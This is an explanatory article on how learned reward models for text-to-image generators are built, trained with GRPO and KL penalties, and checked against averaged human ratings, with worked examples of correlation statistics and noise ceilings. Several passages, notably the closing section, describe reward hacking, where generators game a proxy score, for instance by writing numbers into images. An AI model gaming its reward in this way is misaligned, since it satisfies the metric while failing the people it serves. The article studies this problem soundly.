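# Agreement between learned reward models and human judgements of generated images

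## Generators, reward models and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. After initial training on captioned images, developers commonly fine-tune the generator to produce pictures that people like better. Asking people about every picture would be slow and expensive, so developers use a reward model, which takes a generated image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses for the score. One is best-of-n selection, which samples n images and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. In both uses the score stands in for human judgement, so the result depends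 on agreement, meaning how closely the scores follow what people say about the same images.

### From noise to image

Most of these generators are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images in small steps and teach a network to undo the steps. To make an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, guided by the prompt, until an image remains.

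Flow matching also turns noise into images, but its training method is simpler. It connects a real image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$ with a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, $x_1 - x_0$, from the partly noisy image $x_t$. Generation starts from noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocities back to $t = 0$. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow-matching model used in several experiments, does this in 40 steps by default.

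The same prompt with different starting noise gives different pictures, some better than others. Selection and training both feed on that variation.

### What produces the score

The simplest scorers come from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to represent pictures and texts as vectors in one shared space. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes CLIPScore as the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's vector. It measures how well the image matches the prompt, and was not fitted to human preferences between generated images. Preference-trained reward models are fitted to such preferences. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which keeps CLIP's design (an inner product of the two vectors, multiplied by a learned constant) and adjusts the weights using 583,747 choices from 4,375 users of a web app. The users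 wrote their own prompts and picked between two images. The ImageReward model (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *ImageReward*) starts from BLIP, another image-and-text network, and adds a small network that reduces the combined features to one number. It was fitted to 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators.

Newer preference-trained models replace CLIP and BLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A scoring head replaces the VLM's last layer, which would normally choose the next word. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026), the head is a single linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) put a slightly deeper head on the related Qwen2-VL and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. For the part of the data they annotated themselves, they had 9 to 19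 people judge each pair and kept only pairs with a confidence level above 95% for training.

A VLM can also serve as a scorer without any new training. A developer simply writes instructions and asks it to rate or compare images, which makes it a VLM judge. The instructions vary a good deal:

- The judge in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) sees one image at a time and gives each applicable field a whole number from 0 to 10, where 6 means "normal pass".
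- In *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini receives one criterion at a time and may answer only 1 or 0.
- For prompt alignment, the developers of *WeLM-Image* (2026) show the judge all the images for a prompt together.
- Su and colleagues ask whether this is a good image of the prompt and take the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score, which gives a continuous number where a written rating would give a coarse one.

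Ghosh and colleagues instead use an object detector to check whether the requested objects are in the image, count them, and compare the centres of their bounding boxes to establish which is on the left or on top. CLIP then classifies the colour of each cropped object. The image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. A softer version is useful for training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for counting, so a picture with three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. Such scores are easy to interpret, but they don't measure beauty or realism, and Ghosh and colleagues found that overlapping objects and clip art could mislead the detector.

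### From human choices to a number

People who compare two images say only which they prefer. The standard way to extract a score from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every image $x$ has a score $r(x,c)$ for the prompt $c$, and that the chance of people preferring image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

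$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

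over all pairs, where $x_w$ is the image that people chose. If the model puts the chosen image one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the chosen image one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is accordingly larger.

Xu and colleagues use this loss. Their annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt, and one ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. Kirstain and colleagues write the loss in a slightly different form that also covers ties, with a target probability of one half. Ma and colleagues have the model output a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number. They then average the preference probability over the spreads of the two scores being compared, so an uncertain score counts for less.

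The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every image made from a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons within a prompt therefore determine its images' relative scores but not their absolute level.

### Reinforcement learning on a generator

Reinforcement learning makes actions more probable when they lead to high reward. It requires the probability of each action, but the probability of a finished image is hard to compute for a diffusion model. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) therefore treated each denoising step as a separate action, since the probability of a single step is easy to compute, and gave the reward after the last step. They tested this method, DDPO, on simple rewards such as JPEG file size, as well as on a CLIP-based predictor of aesthetic ratings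 and a comparison between the prompt and a VLM's description of the image. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used a similar method with ImageReward as the reward and added a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Flow-matching models posed a further difficulty because their sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, which leaves no random steps whose probability training could raise. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues (Flow-GRPO) and Xue, Wu and colleagues (*DanceGRPO*) solved this in much the same way. Both methods add fresh noise at each step during training and correct the velocity so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Both also use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" in work on Flow-GRPO since then,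 across images, video, speech and 3D. GRPO also works on autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists several examples. By November 2026 the number of rewards had also grown, with WeLM-Image training against four separate VLM rewards for prompt alignment, aesthetics, rendered text and natural appearance.

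### One step of GRPO

The loop is short, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in generic form:

1. The current generator produces a group of $G$ images for one prompt. Each of these images is a rollout. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24.
2. The reward model scores every rollout, which gives the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

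$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

4. An update to the generator's weights makes the denoising steps behind rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and those behind rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The reward comes only at the end of a rollout, so every denoising step in it receives the same advantage. To discourage large changes, GRPO tracks the ratio of each step's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory.

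Four rollouts with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean reward of 0.5, so their deviations from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.05, about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by it gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The table compares this group with two others that have quite different rewards.

| Rollout | Original rewards | Five points added | Gaps a hundred times smaller | Advantage in all three cases |
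|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.502 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.504 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.506 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.508 | 1.34 |

Only score differences within the group matter. A reward model that scores every image too low by the same amount, or does so only for one kind of prompt, does no damage, because subtracting the group's mean score removes the offset. The size of the differences is also largely removed, so a trivial gap in scores can become a false advantage.

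If every image in a group gets the same score, the generator learns nothing from that group. The advantage formula would then divide zero by zero, so *From Competition to Synergy* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the divisor, which makes every advantage zero. Such ties are a practical problem with VLM judges that write their ratings as whole numbers. In the experiments of *PromptEcho* (2026), a VLM asked for explicit scores often gave every image in a group the same one. *PromptEcho* therefore replaces the written rating with the likelihood that the VLM assigns to the prompt, given the image.

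### The KL penalty

The generator before this fine-tuning is the base model. It already has skills that no reward model fully captures, and training on the reward alone can wear them away. Fan and colleagues give this as their reason for a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the fine-tuned generator and the base model produce the same images equally often, and it grows as the fine-tuned generator concentrates on images that the base model would rarely make. Training then maximises

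$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. For a flow-matching model the penalty at each step reduces to something simple: the squared difference between the two models' velocities, times a factor that depends on the step.

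Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty. With the object-detector reward, the share of correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95% in both runs. An automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty, but stopping the unpenalised run early did not work as a substitute. With PickScore as the reward, the quality measures did not show a similar decline without the penalty, but the outputs converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. All of these quality measures are automatic scorers, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some of them overlap with PickScore.

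Researchers differ on whether to use the penalty. Xue and colleagues saw minimal differences without it and omit it by default, as do Huang and colleagues. The penalty only limits how far the generator moves from its starting point, and does not indicate whether people would endorse the changes that the reward encourages.

### A signal that people do not share

Several people might also rate each image from the four rollouts on a scale of 1 to 5. If the mean ratings are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the reward model and the raters order the images identically, and the update moves the generator towards images that people prefer. If all four means are 3.5, the advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the generator still moves towards the fourth image, although the raters on average rate it no higher than the others. The generator is then trained on differences in reward that do not match any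 difference in human ratings.

Some of a reward model's error may be noise, which favours different features in different groups of images and tends to cancel out over many prompts. A consistent bias is worse because its effects add up. If the model scores glossy surfaces slightly higher whatever the prompt, every group pushes training towards them. The score is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the true reward, the human judgement it was meant to represent. Over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

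When Xue and colleagues trained with HPS-v2.1, a CLIP-based predecessor of HPSv3, as the only reward, the images tended to look unnatural and "oily". Adding CLIP scores as a second reward helped keep them realistic.

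## How agreement with averaged human ratings is measured

Before training anything on a reward model's scores, researchers can check whether those scores agree with human ratings. They collect generated images, ask several people to rate each one, and take the mean rating for each image. They then score the same images with the reward model and compare its scores with the mean ratings. They usually report the result as a single statistic. The choice of statistic matters because two reward models with the same rank correlation can lead to quite different images.

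### Two scorers on five images

Suppose three people rate five images generated from one prompt on a scale of 0 to 5, and two reward models, X and Y, score the same images.

| Image | Mean human rating | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.67 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 2.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X reverses the two best images, and Y reverses the two worst.

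Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line when scores are plotted against ratings. For scores $s_i$ and mean ratings $h_i$ it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. It stays the same if a constant is added to every score or every score is multiplied by the same positive number, so it does not show whether scores are too high overall. It also depends on the gaps between scores. A reward model that ranks every image in the same order as the human ratings can still have an $r$ below 1 if the relationship between its scores and the ratings is not linear.

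Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of values. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an image's two ranks and $n$ is the number of images. Each scorer puts two images one place off, so the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The size of the gaps drops out: reversing two nearly equal images costs as much as reversing two neighbours that people find very different.

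Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. A pair of images is concordant if the scorer and the raters put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Five images form ten pairs, and each scorer orders nine correctly, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.9. Without ties it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so the two measures contain the same information. Both weight every pair equally, wherever it falls in the ranking. Pairwise accuracy is more practical because it needs only choices between images, which is how most datasets for preference-trained reward models record human opinion.

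Other benchmarks record only whether an image is good or bad. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, report two statistics for such labels alongside rank correlations. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random good image scores higher than a random bad one. It ignores the order within each group. Average precision at $k$ covers only the $k$ highest-scored images. A common version calculates, for each good image in that list, the share of good images among those ranked at or above it, then averages those shares.

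| Statistic | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.955 | 0.743 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AUROC, if only A is good | 0.75 | 1 |
| AUROC, if A and B are good | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, if all but E are good | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average precision at 2, if only A is good | 0.5 | 1 |
| Human rating of the top-scored image | 3.67 | 4.33 |

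Pearson's $r$ is higher for X, which puts A and B in the wrong order, than for Y, which does the same with D and E. This is because people rate D and E further apart than A and B, and Y's scores for D and E are also further apart than X's scores for A and B. Either scorer can have the higher AUROC, depending on the threshold that separates good images from bad ones. Only Y gives its highest score to the image that people like best.

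### Ties

A VLM judge that answers in whole numbers might give the five images 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. It makes no outright mistake, but it fails to separate A from B. Spearman's $\rho$ handles this by giving both images the average of the two ranks they occupy, which yields 0.97. The usual tie-corrected form of Kendall's statistic is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_s)(N-T_h)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $N$ is the number of all pairs, and $T_s$ and $T_h$ are the pairs tied in the scores and in the human ratings. Here it is $9/\sqrt{9 \times 10}$, or 0.95.

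Pairwise accuracy has no built-in rule for ties. If a judge ranks nine of ten pairs correctly and ties the other, it scores 1.0 if the evaluator drops the tied pair, 0.95 if the tie earns half a point, and 0.9 if the tie counts as an error. Dropping ties favours judges that give equal scores whenever a pair is difficult, so an accuracy figure for a VLM judge means little unless the tie rule is stated.

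Human ratings contain ties too. The mean of three ratings on a six-point scale can take only 16 values. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for prompts that combine several objects and attributes, discards more detail by rounding the mean of four ratings to a whole number, and notes that the aggregation method affects the measured correlation. If people give every image of a prompt the same label, the correlation for that prompt is undefined, and Kim and colleagues leave such prompts out.

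### The top of the ranking

Best-of-n selection uses only the top-ranked image. From the five images, X selects B and Y selects A. The reversed pair at the bottom of Y's ranking does not affect the result.

Reinforcement learning gradually reaches a similar result. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the image distribution that maximises the training objective multiplies the base model's probability of each image $x$ by $e^{s(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the base model makes the five images equally often, the mean human rating after training can be calculated directly.

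| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Mean human rating with X as reward | Mean human rating with Y as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.18 | 3.13 |
| 0.1 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Close to 0 | 3.67 | 4.33 |

X is a slightly better reward than Y when the penalty is strong. A small change to the generator then shifts probability across all the images, and the mean human rating rises in proportion to the covariance between scores and ratings. X and Y have equally spread scores, but X gains more because its Pearson correlation is higher. As the penalty weakens, the generator stops making D and E, so their relative scores no longer matter and the outcome depends on A and B. X ranks these top two images in the wrong order, which is enough to cause over-optimisation. The mean rating peaks near 3.8 and then falls to 3.67 as the generator replaces A with B, while X's own score keeps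 rising.

A real generator can produce more than five images. Training can also lead it to produce images that score higher than any in the test set, and agreement on the test images is then only indirect evidence of agreement on the new ones.

A scorer's rank correlation with human ratings can be a poor guide to the quality of the images it ranks first. In *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) had ten recent generators make five images for each of 30 text-heavy prompts, and collected at least 50 ratings per image, from 0 to 5, of how well the lettering was drawn. Picking one image at random from each group of five gave a mean rating of 2.57, and always picking the best gave 3.07. They then used automatic scorers to pick, including ResNet50, an image classifier retrained to predict such ratings, and the confidence score of the text-recognition program PaddleOCR. Both had an average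 Spearman correlation of 0.364 within the groups of five, but ResNet50's picks had a mean rating of 2.69 and PaddleOCR's had one of 2.91. TOPIQ, a general image-quality model with a correlation of only 0.096, picked slightly better images than ResNet50.

Some evaluators report a separate figure for the top-scored image. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported that ImageReward had a pairwise accuracy of 65.1% but a recall at 1 of 39.6%. Recall at 1 is based only on the top-scored image of eight.

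### What averaging removes and what it hides

A single rating depends on the image, but also on the rater's attention, how they interpret the scale and how strict they are that day. Averaging reduces these influences, which is the argument for using averaged human ratings as the standard. If each rating equals the image's true value plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the mean of $k$ ratings has variance $\sigma^2/k$, so averaging ratings from nine people cuts the typical error to a third of that in a single rating.

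Averaging also removes differences in taste, which are not errors. An image that half the raters give 5 and the other half give 1 has a mean of 3, the same as an image that every rater gives 3. A reward model that perfectly predicts the mean gives both images the same score.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) measured agreement with both averaged and individual ratings on about 5,000 images from the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, each rated by 15 people. HPSv3's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the averaged ratings, but only 0.40 with individual ratings. Some of that gap is rater noise, but some is stable taste, because a predictor that also received information about the rater and a few of their earlier ratings reached 0.45 with individual ratings. It also did slightly better on the averages, at 0.53, so personal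 information may not account for the whole gain.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such differences are stable, though not for generated images. For artworks, 20 ratings from a person predicted that person's other ratings clearly better than the population's taste did. People differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population, so the average gets the direction of their preference wrong. That share was much smaller when a different sample of people judged the same artworks, so it depends as much on who was rating as on the art. With faces, people differed in how much weight they gave to shared preferences but hardly ever reversed them, and photographs fell in between.

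Automatic scores tend to be closer to the average human rating than to any one person's. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), AI beauty scores were closer to the mean human score than individual people's scores were. That is an advantage if the average is the right target, but *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) argues that sometimes it is not. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, on how their members want to appear in pictures. They fitted a separate scorer for each community to ratings from a designated lead, who rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5. The leads had first built a consensus with their members, so members' views were combined through discussion. However, one person's ratings can't show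 how much the members would have disagreed about those particular images.

### How much raters disagree

Studies often summarise disagreement among raters with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if raters always agree and around 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Recent values for generated images range from about 0.2 to 0.9, and much of the variation comes from the question and the way raters answer it.

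In *KnowVis* (2026), trained annotators who had passed a qualification test rated image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction on five-point scales, with three annotators per image. All three gave the same rating in 57% of cases. Their highest and lowest ratings were one point apart in 30% of cases and at least two points apart in 13%. The resulting $\alpha$ was 0.72.

People can agree more closely on factual questions. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators judged whether 600 images satisfied individual elements of their prompts, with three people per image. They were unanimous on 84.9% of the statements, but this fell to 70.2% for statements about what an image should not contain. People agree far less on cultural questions. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a benchmark of how well images meet the expectations of people in different countries, found values of $\alpha$ between 0.24 and 0.42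 at country level. It also found that ratings of the same images differed between women and men and between age groups, so part of the disagreement is systematic.

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same raters use different answering methods. Six professional annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images from three open generators, using 30 prompts for each skill. The last column of the table gives the share of images on which the highest and lowest answers differed by at least 40% of the scale, which is two points on a scale of 1 to 5.

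| Question | Form of the answer | $\alpha$ | Large disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artefacts | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 62.2% |
| Visual artefacts | Marking the faulty regions | 0.82 | 0% |
| Rendered text | Correct or not | 0.63 | 28.75% |
| Rendered text | Rating | 0.81 | 18.75% |
| Rendered text | Word by word | 0.89 | 3.9% |

The low agreement on artefacts is surprising because the raters were experts looking at current generators. They mostly saw the same faults but disagreed about how many points to deduct. The fall to 0% is weaker evidence of better agreement than the rise in $\alpha$, because the region method scores an image by the share of marked pixels, and two people would have to differ by 40% of the whole image to count as a large disagreement. The 62.2% is not directly comparable with the 13% in *KnowVis*, since the gap between the highest and lowest ratings tends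 to be wider with six ratings than with three.

For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters, the main obstacle was raters' lack of knowledge, and they chose "unsure" 63% of the time. Once they could see three reference pictures, that fell to 2.5%, and $\alpha$ rose from 0.47 to 0.57. Replacing yes-or-no answers with graded ones raised $\alpha$ further, to 0.64.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

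Disagreement among raters limits the correlation that any scorer can reach, because part of the variation in the averaged ratings is chance. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between images. If those differences have variance $V$, a single rating has reliability $\rho_1 = V/(V+\sigma^2)$, and the mean of $k$ ratings has reliability $\rho_k = V/(V+\sigma^2/k)$. Eliminating $V$ and $\sigma^2$ gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

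$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the mean of three ratings has one of $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

Even if a scorer's output equalled the true values, its correlation with this mean would be only the square root of the reliability. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and in the example it is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87. The formula comes from classical test theory, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it for human ratings of how authentic images look.

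| Raters per image | Ceiling if single-rater reliability is 0.2 | Ceiling if single-rater reliability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the correlation with a noiseless average rating. In a 200-image study, Huang and colleagues averaged three raters' scores and found rank correlations of up to 0.76. If single-rater reliability is assumed to be 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.87 and the corrected correlation is $0.76/0.87$, or about 0.88. The formula is meant for Pearson's $r$ and is only approximate for ranks. A correlation of 0.88 would still leave almost a quarter of the variance in the model's scores unexplained by the noiseless average. Correcting for rater noise gives a fairer estimate of agreement but doesn't remove the reward model's own errors, which are the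 ones that reach the generator during training.

To estimate reliability from real data, researchers commonly split the raters of each image at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of means. This correlation, $\rho_{1/2}$, describes half the raters, so the Spearman-Brown formula with $k=2$ converts it to the full number. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) writes the resulting ceiling as

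$$\sqrt{\frac{2\rho_{1/2}}{1+\rho_{1/2}}}$$

and averages over many splits before taking the root. Another route is the intraclass correlation, which estimates the reliability of a single rating from the variances. In *SCRIBE* (2026) the two methods gave ceilings within 0.005 of each other.

Unreliable human ratings limit measured agreement in practice. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) analysed 3,669 ratings of how safe places look in images, about seven per image. The estimated reliability was 0.138 for a single rating and 0.525 for an image's mean rating. Even a perfect scorer would therefore be expected to correlate with those means at only a little over 0.7.

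Krippendorff's $\alpha$ measures agreement between single ratings, whereas the ceiling applies to their mean, so $\alpha$ is not itself a ceiling. The annotators in *SANEval* had an $\alpha$ of 0.848, and the benchmark's documentation notes that this does not limit Pearson's $r$. Substituting $\alpha$ for $\rho_1$ gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. With three raters, the $\alpha$ of 0.39 for artefact ratings would give a ceiling of about 0.81, and the lowest $\alpha$ in *CulturalFrames*, 0.24, would give about 0.70.

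A held-out person's score is not an upper limit either. *NegT2IBench* compares each annotator's labels with the majority of the other two, but compares automatic evaluators with the majority of all three. The three-person majority is less noisy, so an evaluator can outscore the average annotator without being more reliable than a person. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) uses the split-half correlation itself as the limit for predicting viewers' emotions. For ratings of how arousing AI-generated images are, that correlation was 0.69, but a scorer that knew the true values would reach at least $\sqrt{0.69}$, or 0.83. The best model in the study scored well below even 0.69, so the true shortfall is larger than the study's percentages suggest.

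Pairwise accuracy can be misread in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, almost exactly ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1%. A scorer that always picks the majority's choice could be more accurate than a single person, so ImageReward may still be well below the highest achievable accuracy. If 77.7% of people favour the same image in every pair, two random people agree 65.3% of the time ($0.777^2 + 0.223^2$), while the majority's choice matches a random person's 77.7% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no scorer can exceed 65.3%. The true ceiling lies between 65.3% and 77.7%, but the agreement rate alone does not determine where.

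None of these calculations distinguishes random rating error from real differences in taste. If half the population loves an image and the other half hates it, a small sample of raters gives an unstable mean, which lowers the calculated reliability. More raters would bring the ceiling close to 1, but the mean would still describe few of the raters' opinions.

### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

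Most test sets contain many prompts, and evaluators can compute the correlation across them in two ways. A pooled correlation uses all the images in one list. A within-prompt correlation compares only images made from the same prompt, and is then averaged over prompts. The two can differ greatly, as a set of eight images shows.

| Prompt | Mean human ratings | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
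| An apple on a table | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.81, 0.83 |
| A chess game reflected in a spoon | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.31, 0.33 |

The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.91 because the reward model correctly scores the images of apples higher than the images of chess games. Within each prompt, Pearson's $r$, Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$ are all exactly zero, so the model's scores separate the easy prompt from the hard one but don't identify the better images within either.

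GRPO compares each image only with others from the same prompt, so it never compares an image of an apple with one of a chess game. The four apple images receive advantages of −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces the image that people rate 4.0 and most strongly discourages the one they rate 4.5. Across the group, the effects on the expected human rating cancel out, so a small update leaves it unchanged. Best-of-n has the same limitation because it also chooses among images from one prompt.

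Conversely, a reward model could have a pooled correlation close to zero and still give GRPO a perfect ordering to train on, if it ordered the images of every prompt correctly but added an arbitrary constant to each prompt's scores.

Koltsov and colleagues computed both figures for the 1,500 images described above. The five images in each group share a generator as well as a prompt, so they differ only in their starting noise, like the rollouts in a GRPO group.

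| Scorer | Pooled Spearman | Spearman within one prompt and generator |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQA, their own scorer for rendered text | 0.837 | 0.382 |
| PaddleOCR | 0.787 | 0.364 |
| ResNet50 | 0.731 | 0.364 |
| Qwen3-VL as a VLM judge | 0.424 | 0.049 |

The judge looks weak but usable when scores from all groups are pooled, but its scores were almost unrelated to human ratings within a group. Koltsov and colleagues raised the within-group agreement to 0.249 by showing the judge each cropped piece of text separately and averaging the scores, which suggests that small defects had been hard to detect in the full image.

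Some decline is expected for any scorer. Images from the same prompt and generator resemble each other, so the real differences are smaller while the rating noise stays the same size. Suppose the noise in the averaged ratings has variance 0.1. If real quality has variance 1.0 across the whole test set, the reliability is 0.91 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.95. If real quality has variance 0.1 within a prompt, the reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.71. A within-prompt correlation should therefore be judged against a ceiling computed within prompts. Koltsov and colleagues' data have at least 50 ratings per image, so rater noise is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.049, and ANTIQA detected much more signal in the same groups.

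Correlations computed on groups of five or ten images are unstable, so they must be averaged over many prompts. Kim and colleagues compute their statistics separately for each prompt on 50 images. An alternative is to remove the prompt's influence before pooling the images. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of image generators' safety, ranks all images together, subtracts the average rank of each prompt and each generator, and correlates the remainders. This uses all the data at once, but it assumes that prompt and generator each shift the ranks by a fixed amount.

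### Ranking images and ranking generators

Researchers also use reward models to compare generators. They average the scores of many images from each generator and check whether the resulting ranking matches the human one. This is a much easier test than scoring single images, because a reward model's errors partly cancel in an average over hundreds of images, and the differences between an old generator and a new one are often large.

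Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by ImageReward's mean score over 1,000 images each. The order matched the human ranking exactly (Spearman correlation 1.00), although ImageReward chose the wrong image in about a third of single pairs. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with a current VLM judge. Its Kendall's $\tau_b$ with human rankings of the images within a task was 0.557, and its Spearman correlation with the human ranking of models was 0.958.

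Two sets of human ratings can agree closely when averaged by generator but much less on individual images. Koltsov and colleagues asked people to rate the overall quality of each image and, separately, the quality of its lettering. Averaged by generator, the two ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, but among images made by the same generator from the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.51. A reward based on lettering could therefore rank the ten generators almost perfectly by overall quality and still often favour the worse image when used to train any one of them.

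## Early evidence that poor agreement leads to over-optimisation

In 2023 and 2024, several groups fine-tuned early versions of Stable Diffusion on reward models and found that the images eventually got worse. Most were developing training methods and mentioned the problem only briefly, as *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Kim and colleagues then studied it directly by measuring how well four reward models agreed with people and using the same four to select images and train a generator. The generators from this period are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

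### Noise and near-identical images

In 2023, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for images that were hard to compress as JPEG files, and it produced high-frequency noise (fine speckle and sharp edges). This was a correct solution, because the reward measured only file size. A second reward, computed from a VLM's description of the image, did not match what they wanted. When they asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture, as in one image with "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

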